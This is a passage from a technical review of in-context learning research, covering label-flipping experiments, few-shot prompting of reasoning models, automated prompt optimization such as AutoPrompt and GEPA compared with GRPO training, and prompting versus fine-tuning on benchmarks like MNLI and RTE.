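Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, give the difference between task recognition and task learning a precise form. A model that only recognizes a task uses the demonstrations' inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, but it makes no difference which label goes with which input:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p_\theta(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

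For a model that learns the task, the pairing matters. Experimenters can therefore separate the two by changing the labels, as in these invented demonstrations:

| Review in the prompt | Correct label | Random label | Flipped label | Unrelated label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours I will never get back. | negative | negative | positive | foo |
| The best performance of her career. | positive | negative | negative | bar |
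| I left before the end. | negative | positive | positive | foo |
| A joy from the first scene. | positive | positive | negative | bar |

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones. They tested six models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, on up to 26 data sets that each had a fixed choice of answers. The prompts usually contained 16 demonstrations. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. Models generally still did much better than with no demonstrations, even though random labelling makes about half the labels wrong on a task with two possible answers.

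Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as the labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the program picked the most likely label for each input. It had almost no effect when the program picked the label that made the input most likely. If the prompt contained only inputs or only labels, the models did about as badly as with no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by supplying the set of possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the format. They argue that these models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels.

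Some effects were much larger than the averages. On a data set of financial news, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, by nearly 14 points. GPT-3 was the only model tested that had more than 13 billion weights, and Min and colleagues tested it on just six of the data sets because of the expense.

### Flipped labels and new ones

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in the prompt so that they contradicted what a model had learned in training. Unlike random labels, flipped labels give the model an alternative rule to follow. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations per class, and the researchers scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignored the flipping would keep its usual score, and one that followed it perfectly would score about 0%.

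Flipping the labels on the examples in the prompt cut the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the flipped answer more than three-quarters of the time. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and even the full-size GPT-3 fell only to the level of guessing.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override earlier training appears as models get larger. Their evidence that the models differ is clearer than their evidence that size explains the difference. They classed the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 as "small" because it behaved like the small models, and OpenAI has not published the size of text-davinci-002. PaLM's three versions provide a better test because they had the same training data and differed only in size.

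Instruction training also affected the results. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on instructions. Its accuracy never fell below chance when the labels were flipped, but it learned meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" better than PaLM did. Instruction training may make it harder to steer a model against the ordinary meaning of words, but text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained on instructions, followed flipped labels more closely than any PaLM model.

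GPT-3 could learn labels that had no earlier meaning. Pan and colleagues used numbers as labels on 16 data sets, removed every other clue to the task from the prompt, and changed which number stood for which class from one test question to the next. The smaller versions of GPT-3 did poorly, but the full-size model, given 16 demonstrations, was about as accurate as it was with ordinary labels. With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same regardless of model size or the number of demonstrations. Even small models therefore seem able to recognize a task, while learning improves with model size and more demonstrations.

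Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, provide some of the best evidence that frozen models can learn from a prompt. They took private messages that two of them had exchanged, which could not have been in any training data, and had models identify who wrote each one. All the LLaMA-2 models they tested, from 7 to 70 billion weights, did better than chance, and the larger ones did best. Training may have given the models a general ability to distinguish writing styles, but they could learn which style belonged to which person only from the prompt.

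Kossen and colleagues also repeated the random-label experiment with different numbers of demonstrations, up to the most that fit in the context window. They measured both the probability that a model gave to the correct answer and whether its top choice was right. On film reviews, random labels lowered the average log probability of the correct answer by 0.51 for the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2, which is like going from 90% confidence to 54%. Accuracy often changed much less, since a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 54% instead of 90% still chooses it.

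They then compared the models with an idealized learner that gives all examples equal weight and eventually follows any consistent rule. The models did neither. With flipped labels, they gave the flipped answer more often than not, but with less certainty than they gave ordinary answers, and this gap levelled off as the prompt filled up. Stating in the prompt that the labels were flipped helped at first but eventually made no difference. When half the demonstrations had ordinary labels and half had flipped ones, the models leaned towards whichever kind came later.

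### Why these results are compatible

Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in experimental design. Consistently flipped labels are strong evidence against a rule the model already has, but random labels are weak evidence because they are right about half the time on a two-way task. This fits the Bayesian explanation of in-context learning, in which the model combines evidence from the demonstrations with expectations from training. Min and colleagues also mostly tested small models with 16 demonstrations and scored whether the top answer was right, and each of these choices makes an effect of labels harder to detect.

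Wei and colleagues say that small models do not change their predictions when the labels are flipped, but Kossen and colleagues say that their own results contradict this. Kossen and colleagues also dispute that large models fully override their training, since the loss of confidence persists. This second dispute depends partly on what counts as overriding, because a model can give the flipped label nearly every time and still be less sure of it.

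On familiar tasks such as classifying film reviews, much of the benefit of demonstrations can come from the model recognizing a task it already knows. But frozen models can also learn at least simple new rules from a prompt, so prompting is not limited to tasks they already know. Models develop both abilities during training on text. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete during that training, and that models with more competition tend to do worse at in-context learning overall.

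In all these label experiments, the model chooses from a short list of answers. Attaching "foo" to bad reviews is much easier than learning a language or a branch of mathematics. Pan and colleagues point out that a model might handle new labels by linking them to concepts it already has, which would be an advanced kind of recognition. The results with private messages are harder to explain that way, though the models only had to tell two people apart.

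### Demonstrations for models trained to reason

Demonstrations for mathematics problems often include worked solutions to get the model to write out its own steps before it answers. Many newer models do this without examples because their developers trained them to reason at length. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model largely by rewarding correct answers. The paper reports that few-shot prompts "consistently" lowered R1's performance and advises users to state the problem and the desired output format without examples.

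DeepSeek gives no figures with this remark. It does report that R1, given three demonstrations, scored 92.2 on DROP, the reading test on which GPT-3 scored 36.5. R1 can evidently still do well with examples in the prompt, but without a zero-shot score for comparison, we can't tell whether they lowered its score.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*. They tested seven reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on six sets of mathematics problems. Five were smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output (distillation). Adding either worked examples or the phrase "Let's think step by step" improved accuracy in 72% of cases, and one example helped more than several. On AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, five worked examples raised the 32-billion-weight model's accuracy from 10.0% to 43.3%.

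But *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) records DeepSeek's own score for that model on AIME 2024 as 72.6%, so the zero-shot set-up in Ge and colleagues' experiment was probably not working properly. Without examples, the model produced an average of 414 expressions of second thoughts, such as "Wait", per AIME problem, compared with fewer than three when it was given examples. The examples may have stopped the model from looping. That would be a real benefit, but a better zero-shot set-up could apparently have provided it too.

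Other tests found no gain from worked examples. *Thinking with Nothinking Calibration* (2025) reports that they did not improve the 7-billion-weight distilled model's results on a standard set of mathematics problems, however many the prompt contained. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that worked examples gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models no advantage over a simple request to reason step by step. The examples mainly put the answers in the expected format.

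One possible reason is that the usual worked examples date from weaker models and are worse than what a reasoning model writes unaided. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested this by using R1's own solutions to similar problems as examples, and accuracy still fell. Across five Qwen3 and distilled R1 models, one example lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4 to 8%.

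Wang and colleagues found two faults in the models' reasoning. When an example resembled the new question, the models copied steps from it that did not apply. In one case, the example and the new question both used the digits 1 to 8, and a model reused a step about splitting them into two groups with equal sums, although the new question was about divisibility. The models also failed to carry over methods that would have helped. Choosing similar examples may have made the copying worse, so the losses might be smaller with examples that look less like the question.

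The same examples became useful when Wang and colleagues changed how they presented them. They had a model compare the example with the new question, write down which methods should carry over, and then solve the question using those notes but not the example. With a further step in which the model revised its reasoning, the method raised the 7-billion-weight distilled model's AIME 2025 score 12 points above its zero-shot score. Without that step, it raised GPT-4.1's score from 34% to 48%. The examples therefore contained information the models could use, but putting them straight into the prompt was a poor way to supply it.

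These tests are from 2025, and nearly all concern mathematics or science, where the question already states the whole task. They do not show how much demonstrations help a reasoning model when the question leaves part of the task unstated, for example when a company wants its emails sorted into private categories. Training to reason does not seem to make models ignore their prompts. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1 readily follows information in its prompt that contradicts what it learned in training.

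### The best possible prompt

These experiments only compare prompts with one another, so the highest score they record is a lower bound on what the best possible prompt could achieve. That score can still be far above a typical result. On a second set of film reviews, the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3 averaged 68.0% over the orders that Lu and colleagues tried, but the best orders reached 87.4%. They tried only 24 orders of each of five random sets of demonstrations, so other prompts might have done better.

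## Experiments that search for better prompts

Early users of GPT-3 pointed out in mid-2020 that a low few-shot score can reflect either a limit of the model or a poor prompt. The writer Gwern Branwen wrote in a tweet, reproduced in the MetaFilter thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020): "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Branwen added that most of GPT-3's apparent failures had gone away with a different prompt or different settings. A blog post from the same month, arr.am's *GPT-3* (2020), likewise argues that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work.

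Small changes to a prompt can hide an ability almost completely. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) had a program look for harmless-looking additions to a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail. It chose a few pieces of trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. With these in the instructions, accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition fell from 76% to 10%, so someone who tested only that prompt might have concluded that the model was very bad at mathematics. The model ended most responses by copying the placeholder for the final answer instead of replacing it with a number.

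Taken too far, though, this argument would make it impossible to show that a model can't do something, since someone can always blame the prompt. A failure is stronger evidence after a long search for prompts, or when there is an independent reason to expect it, such as GPT-3's lack of direct access to letters when it had to reverse words. A success can also mislead. The best of a hundred prompts tried on a short test may have scored well by luck, so it needs to be tested again on questions that weren't used to choose it. A prompt that gives away the answer also shows little about the model.

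### Instructions instead of demonstrations

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that Brown and colleagues had underestimated what GPT-3 could do without demonstrations. They tested this on French-to-English translation, using two mid-sized versions of GPT-3 that they believed had 6.7 and 13 billion weights. Their simplest prompt was "French:", the sentence to translate, and "English:". Another said that a "masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase". They scored the results on the standard 100-point scale for translation.

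| Prompt | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' format, no demonstrations | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Brown and colleagues' format, 10 demonstrations | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French: … English:", no demonstrations | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| "French: … English:", 1 demonstration | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "French: … English:", 10 demonstrations | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "Masterful French translator", no demonstrations | 26.5 | 32.9 |

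With the larger model, a simple prompt that named the two languages worked better than ten demonstrations in the original format. Adding ten demonstrations to the simple prompt made almost no difference, and adding one made the translations worse. From the output, Reynolds and McDonell judged that GPT-3 was treating the example as the start of a story and the new sentence as its continuation. They concluded that demonstrations often locate a task the model has already learned.

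These results cover only one task, which GPT-3 had clearly learned in training. Brown and colleagues had reported 38.3 for their 13-billion-weight model with 64 demonstrations, which is higher than any score in the table. Reynolds and McDonell could not run that many demonstrations, and most of their scores for the original prompts were lower than the published ones, so the two sets of results are hard to compare. Still, the published zero-shot score for that model was 22.4, about 11 points below the score for the simple prompt, which just named the two languages.

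### Chain-of-thought prompting

Reynolds and McDonell also noticed that GPT-3 did poorly when a problem required a lot of computation between one word and the next, and that making the model break the problem into parts helped. Users had been sharing this trick online since 2020. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested it systematically in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022).

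Chain-of-thought prompting changes only the answers in the demonstrations. Suppose a problem asks how many pens are left after someone takes 5 pens from 4 boxes of 6. An ordinary demonstration gives only the answer, 19. A chain-of-thought demonstration first shows the working, 4 × 6 = 24 and 24 − 5 = 19. With eight such demonstrations, the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion weights, solved 56.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. It solved 17.9% with ordinary demonstrations of the same eight problems.

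The gain from chain-of-thought prompting depended heavily on model size. The 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM fell from 4.9% to 4.1% on GSM8K, and small models tended to write fluent steps that made no sense. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) then showed that demonstrations were not essential. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question raised text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%.

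Chain-of-thought prompting was the largest early case of a new prompt revealing that a low score had understated a model's ability. With an ordinary few-shot prompt, PaLM scored less than a third of what the same weights could achieve. But besides stating the task more clearly, chain-of-thought prompting gives the model more computation. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out steps increases the total and lets the model reuse intermediate results.

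Developers have since trained models to reason like this without being prompted to. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the main way of improving reasoning today. Much of what the prompt used to supply is now in the weights, so a phrase that helps a 2022 model a great deal may help a current one very little.

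### AutoPrompt

People wrote all of these prompts by hand. *AUTOPROMPT* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) automated the search for prompts, using BERT and RoBERTa, two small models that fill in a blank in a text. To classify film reviews, the program added the same few "trigger" tokens after each one, followed by a blank. It then determined the verdict from the words the model gave a high probability of filling the blank.

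The program starts with meaningless triggers and improves them one at a time. It runs the model on a batch of labelled reviews and computes the gradient of $\log p(y \mid \text{prompt})$, the log probability of the correct verdict, with respect to the input vector of one trigger. This gradient indicates how the log probability would change if the vector moved slightly in any direction. For every word in the vocabulary, with input vector $\mathbf{w}$, the program then estimates how good a replacement it would be:

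$$\mathbf{w}^{T} \, \nabla \log p(y \mid \text{prompt})$$

The estimate is rough, because a gradient is reliable only for small changes and replacing a word is a large one. The program therefore takes the 10 or 100 most promising words, tries each on a second batch of reviews, and keeps the best. After many rounds it returns the prompt that did best on separate development data.

The best prompt that AutoPrompt found for RoBERTa added "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after each review. With it, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the SST-2 film reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt written by Shin and colleagues and 96.7% after fine-tuning. BERT scored 82.3% with an AutoPrompt prompt, 63.2% with the handwritten one and 93.5% after fine-tuning. AutoPrompt worked less well for judging whether one sentence follows from another. On a version of that test with three equally common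 answers, BERT scored 55.4%, above the 33.3% expected from guessing but well below the 84.0% it reached after fine-tuning.

Most of this ability probably comes from the weights. The search on film reviews used at most six triggers, and six choices from RoBERTa's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens carry less than 100 bits of information. The program also picked a few words to stand for each verdict. Together, these choices hold too little information to encode a method for judging film reviews. The search did require many labelled examples and access to the weights, though it didn't change them. Later methods trained the inserted vectors directly, without requiring them to match any word.

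### Prompts written by language models

A language model can also write candidate prompts, which requires no access to the weights and produces readable text. Reynolds and McDonell suggested this in 2021. Later systems repeat a cycle in which a model proposes prompts, a program scores them on labelled questions, and the model uses the scores to propose better ones. MIPROv2, a widely used example, generates instructions and demonstrations, then uses a statistical model to predict which combinations are worth testing.

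A score reveals that a prompt failed but not why. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, has a model read what went wrong before it rewrites the prompt. Agrawal and colleagues designed it for systems that call a language model several times, with a separate prompt for each step. One of their systems answers questions by searching Wikipedia, summarizing what it finds, writing a further search query, and so on. GEPA works as follows:

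1. Divide the labelled examples into a training set and a validation set. Start a pool of candidates with one simple set of prompts.
2. For each validation question, find the candidates that score highest on it. Discard any candidate that another one matches or beats everywhere, then choose among the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more questions.
3. Run the chosen candidate on three training examples and record everything: the model's reasoning, its searches, its answers, the scores and any written feedback.
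4. Show this record to a language model and ask it to rewrite the prompt for one step.
5. Run the new version on the same three examples. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and test it on the whole validation set.
6. When the budget runs out, return the candidate with the highest average on the validation set.

The selection rule in step 2 keeps prompts that are best at something, even if they are mediocre on average. With this rule, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, by 12.4 points across four tasks. When Agrawal and colleagues always rewrote the current best candidate instead, the gain was only 6.1 points because the search tended to get stuck after one early success.

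### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that changes the weights. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out how GRPO works. The model answers each question several times, and each answer gets a reward $r_i$. The training program compares it with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

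It then makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and the others less probable. If 3 of 12 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, each right answer has an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 12 are wrong, it learns nothing from them.

The comparison covered six tasks. HotpotQA and HoVer require finding the Wikipedia articles needed to answer a question or check a claim. IFBench tests whether a model obeys precise instructions, such as using a word at least three times. PUPA requires getting help from an outside model without revealing private information. AIME 2025 and LiveBench-Math are mathematics tests. GRPO needs access to the weights, so Agrawal and colleagues could use it only on Qwen3 8B.

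| Task | Qwen3 8B, starting prompt | Qwen3 8B, GRPO | Qwen3 8B, GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, starting prompt | GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 69.0 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 51.7 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 52.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 64.1 |
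| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 65.2 |

GEPA beat GRPO by an average of 6 points across six tasks, but nearly all of that lead came from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four, the average difference was less than a point. GRPO scored 6 points higher on AIME 2025, but that test has only 30 questions, each asked five times, so the gap amounts to about two questions.

GEPA also used far fewer trial runs, or rollouts, than GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues report up to 35 times fewer. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts, while GRPO used 24,000 in total. Counting every rollout, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 per task, about 3 to 13 times fewer than GRPO. The GEPA runs on GPT-4.1 Mini cost 86 dollars for all six tasks.

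The win over GRPO means less if Agrawal and colleagues trained with it poorly, and there are signs that better training was possible. GRPO improved the average by only 3.7 points and made IFBench slightly worse. Agrawal and colleagues mention that other work with GRPO uses up to hundreds of thousands of runs. They trained small LoRA corrections instead of all the weights, and they combined the gradients from 20 steps before each update, so 500 steps may have produced as few as 25 updates. However, they tried several training settings by hand, and training all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer left a similar gap.

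The two methods also received different information on HotpotQA. GEPA got written feedback listing the articles that the system had yet to find, whereas GRPO got only a score. The starting prompt was also very poor. For the second search, it instructed the model only to take the question and a summary and "produce the fields query". GEPA's version explained that the query should target what the first search had missed. Much of the 20-point gain may therefore have come from explaining the task.

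*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes how efficiently a method finds good behaviour from what behaviour it can produce at all. GEPA's results show that rewriting a prompt can be a more efficient use of a few thousand trial runs than training the weights, but they don't show that prompts can produce everything that training can.

GEPA's prompts also supply knowledge, rather than only bringing out what is already in the weights. GEPA instructs the rewriting model to include specialized facts about the task, because the assistant may not have access to them later. The resulting prompt may contain a summary of the training examples and be a thousand tokens or longer. This is a good way to steer a frozen model, but the success of such a prompt is weak evidence that the model already had the knowledge, unlike the success of AutoPrompt's handful of odd words.

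### Notes that grow with experience

Two other methods from 2025 keep a growing set of notes in the prompt. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* copies the structure of GRPO but does not change the weights. The model answers a question several times, compares the answers in words instead of computing $A_i$, and writes down what the better ones did right. These notes go into the prompt for later questions.

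*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) uses a similar set of notes but changes it only through small, separate edits. The researchers found that asking a model to rewrite long notes in full could ruin them. In one run, a single rewrite cut the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% reached without any notes. With small edits, the method beat strong baselines by an average of 10.6% on tasks where a model acts as an agent.

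Developers can improve a model's prompt and its weights together. Zhang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-v3.1 with reinforcement learning under several system prompts at once. After each round, the model reviewed its attempts under the most successful prompt and edited that prompt. On BeyondAIME, a set of problems at least as hard as AIME's, this combination scored 45.1%, against 38.8% for reinforcement learning alone. The gain was 4.3 points on AIME 2025 and 2.7 on another competition. The combination also beat prompt search without training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that prompts are well suited to holding explicit strategies, while training helps the model carry them out more reliably.

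### Later tests of GEPA

An independent test from October 2026 found that GEPA helped on one task and not on another. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested the official software on two newer reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, starting from one-line prompts. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy on new questions rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. On HotpotQA, DeepSeek's score did not change significantly, and for Qwen the search returned its starting prompt.

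The HotpotQA result is consistent with the original one. Agrawal and colleagues' system had to search Wikipedia for the right articles, and most of the instructions GEPA wrote for it were about how to search. Giummarra and colleagues gave their models ten paragraphs that included the two relevant ones. The models needed little explanation of that task, and a carefully hand-written prompt lowered both scores by about 2 points.

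Part of the gain on MATH-500 came from how the answers were formatted. GEPA's prompt for DeepSeek included instructions to write only the final answer after the reasoning and to give exact values instead of decimals. The scoring program could read a final answer in 94.0% of responses, up from 90.4%. Some of the other answers newly marked correct may have been right before but written in the wrong notation.

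Giummarra and colleagues also show how a search can fool the person running it. If a program tests $k$ prompts on the same $n$ questions and keeps the best, that prompt will look better than the original even when none of them is. The expected size of this illusory gain is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{2 \ln k},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, from question to question, of the difference between the two prompts' scores. With 50 questions, 20 candidates and a $\sigma$ of 0.24, it comes to 8.3 points. Under those conditions, another optimizer, SkillOpt, improved DeepSeek's score by 6 points on the questions it used for selection and by 0.4 points on new ones. On HotpotQA it raised Qwen's selection score by 15.6 points and then lowered the score on new questions by 3.2. The formula treats the candidates as independent, which they are not, so it is only a rough guide.

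GEPA's gains tend to be smaller when the starting prompt is good. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) applied it to a hand-written prompt for a model that reviews another model's use of software tools. Scores on two measures rose from 91.0% to 92.5% and from 87.6% to 90.4%, while the prompt grew from 358 tokens to 1,599. GEPA also does not always beat other optimizers. *PrefPO* (2026), which introduces a competing method, reports that GEPA scored highest among the optimizers on two of nine tasks, though its average of 0.870 was very close to the new method's 0.875.

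It is unclear how well these prompts transfer between models. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimized for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) reports less success. A prompt optimized on DeepSeek-V3.2 raised that model's algebra score from 91.7% to 100%, but hand-written chain-of-thought prompts worked better with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both tests and with GLM 5 on algebra. All the percentages are consistent with tests of just 36 questions, so DeepSeek-V3.2 may have answered only three more algebra questions correctly.

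### When a search finds nothing

A failed prompt search does not prove that a model needs training, though researchers sometimes treat it as proof. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) used GEPA to improve Qwen3 8B at noughts and crosses. The model got clearly better but still played much worse than one of the simple programs used for comparison. Against another opponent, it played only 6 different games in 200, down from 96. The paper concluded that closing the gap would require changing the weights. That may be true, but the evidence is one run of one search method.

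*p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that searching for a better prompt can fail. They tried to find a better system prompt for a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, using the 30 questions of AIME 2024 as training data. GEPA's prompt made almost no difference, with the model scoring 46.9% on AIME 2025 with it and 47.0% without it. A second method, which used reinforcement learning to train another copy of the model to write prompts, did no better at 47.2%. Both methods did improve the same model's score on IFBench, from 35.0% to more than 39%.

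Gao and colleagues traced the difference to noise. Take one question and $N$ prompts, where prompt $n$ leads to a right answer with probability $p_n$. If a program samples $M$ answers per prompt, the variance of the measured scores is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \frac{p_n(1-p_n)}{M} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} (p_n - \bar{p})^2.$$

The first term comes from luck in sampling the answers, and the second from real differences between the prompts. On IFBench the real differences were larger, so the search could identify better prompts. On AIME the luck was larger. With 30 questions and one answer to each, luck alone can shift a prompt's score by around 9 points, enough to hide an improvement of 3 or 4. Using more questions reduces the effect of luck, but it also shrinks the real differences, because a prompt that helps with one problem may hurt with another.

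In one experiment, the researchers discarded most of the training data and kept the questions on which the choice of prompt mattered most. Training the prompt-writer on two of the 30 questions produced a prompt that raised the frozen model's score from 47.0% to 54.0% on AIME 2025 and from 54.4% to 62.2% on AIME 2026. The prompt also improved the scores of a larger Qwen3 model. This was the best of several selections of questions, and one of the others lowered the scores. With a 1.7-billion-weight model, the best gain on either test was only about 2 points. On IFBench, using fewer questions made the results worse.

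The successful prompt contained almost no mathematics. It instructed the model to write out its raw thoughts, including doubts, dead ends and backtracking, and so was a later variant of "Let's think step by step". GEPA's prompt had become mostly advice about particular kinds of geometry problems.

Giummarra and colleagues define a model's headroom on a task as $H = s_{\max} - s_{\text{base}}$, its score with the best possible prompt minus its score with the starting prompt. Nobody can observe $s_{\max}$. A search gives only a lower bound on it, which a better search can raise. On AIME 2025, a better search raised the largest known gain from nearly nothing to 7 points on the same model.

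## Comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning on labelled tasks

In an appendix to their 2021 paper on LoRA, Hu and colleagues compared prompting GPT-3 with fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning performed much better on both tasks they tried.

### The direct test on GPT-3

Both tasks involve judging whether one statement follows from another. RTE has two possible answers, yes and no. MNLI has three, because it divides statements that don't follow into those that contradict the first statement and those that don't. For example, "I never knew the man" contradicts "I knew him and liked and respected him".

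| Task | Guessing | GPT-3, few-shot | GPT-3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 33.3% | 40.6% | 89.5% |
| RTE | about 50% | 69.0% | 85.4% |

This test uses the same model for both methods but gives them very different amounts of data. The MNLI prompt contained six demonstrations, two for each answer, while the fine-tuned model trained on about 393,000 examples, some 65,000 times as many. Hu and colleagues also adjusted the learning rate for fine-tuning and reported the best validation score from each run, but they describe no search for a better prompt. They took the few-shot score for RTE from Brown and colleagues, whose prompt had 32 demonstrations.

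Another experiment in the same paper shows how fine-tuned GPT-3 does on MNLI with less data:

| Training examples | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.2% | 63.8% |
| 1,000 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| 10,000 | 88.9% | 89.2% |
| about 393,000 | 89.5% | 91.7% |

Fine-tuning all the weights on 1,000 examples scored within 4 points of fine-tuning on the full set, so the size of MNLI explains little of the gap between fine-tuning and prompting. With 100 examples, fine-tuning still scored about 20 points above the prompt. But there is no score for a prompt with 100 demonstrations, which would hardly have fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token window. The demonstrations would have had to average about 20 tokens each, which is very short for two sentences and a label.

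The score of 40.6% may also reflect an unlucky prompt. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five small instruction-trained models on MNLI with up to 15 demonstrations. Microsoft's 3.8-billion-weight Phi-4 Mini gave the same answer to every question with one demonstration and still did badly with five. With 15 it reached 80.7%, close to the 80.9% of the study's best model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. A test that stopped at six demonstrations could have missed most of Phi-4 Mini's ability.

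These models may have seen similar questions in training, so their scores are weak evidence of what a base model could do. Their scores are also about 10 points below the published scores of fine-tuned models, 91.1% for DeBERTa Large and 92.2% for T5. The gap can be wider in languages with little training text. *MELABenchv1* (2025) compares prompted models with smaller fine-tuned ones on tasks in Maltese. One demonstration narrowed the gap, but the fine-tuned models still did much better on most tasks.

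### Equal data, different models

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, fine-tuned a model on as few examples as Brown and colleagues had put in their prompts, between 20 and 70 per task. They started from T0, an 11-billion-weight version of T5 that its developers had already fine-tuned on many tasks written as prompts. Their method, T-Few, multiplies some of the network's intermediate results by trained numbers. These numbers all start at 1, so training begins from the unchanged model, and they can later be folded into the weights. The numbers for one task take up 4.2 megabytes.

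Liu and colleagues tested T-Few on nine data sets that T0 had not trained on. T-Few averaged 72.4%, and the full-size GPT-3 averaged 66.6% with few-shot prompts. T0 already matched GPT-3 before T-Few training, scoring 66.9% on the same tasks with no examples. T0's base model scored only 49.6% with few-shot prompts. About 17 of the 23 points between the base model and T-Few therefore came from T0's earlier training on other tasks, and fewer than 6 came from examples of the task itself.

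This result shows that a small model with the right general training can beat a prompted model 16 times its size. It doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning on a few examples, because the two models differ in many other ways. T0 would also have been a poor choice for comparing the two methods on a single model, because Liu and colleagues found that it did worse with few-shot prompts than without them.

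T-Few was also developed on a smaller T0 using the same nine data sets, which may have inflated its score. RAFT is a cleaner test, since it has 11 practical classification tasks with 50 labelled examples each and hidden test answers. T-Few scored 75.8% there without any adjustment for individual tasks, while people scored 73.5% and GPT-3 62.7%.

### Equal data and equal models

Some researchers had argued that prompting works better than fine-tuning on questions unlike the examples, because a fine-tuned model picks up accidental patterns in its training data. Most of their evidence came from comparing a prompted GPT-3 with fine-tuned models hundreds of times smaller. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods on the same models, using seven sizes of Meta's OPT from 125 million to 30 billion weights. They gave each method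 16 examples and drew ten sets of examples for each model size.

The models learned from RTE or from a two-answer version of MNLI. Mosbach and colleagues tested them on more questions of the same kind and on HANS, a data set designed to catch models that judge whether one sentence follows from another by the words they share. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" has the same words as "The lawyer thanked the judge" but does not follow from it.

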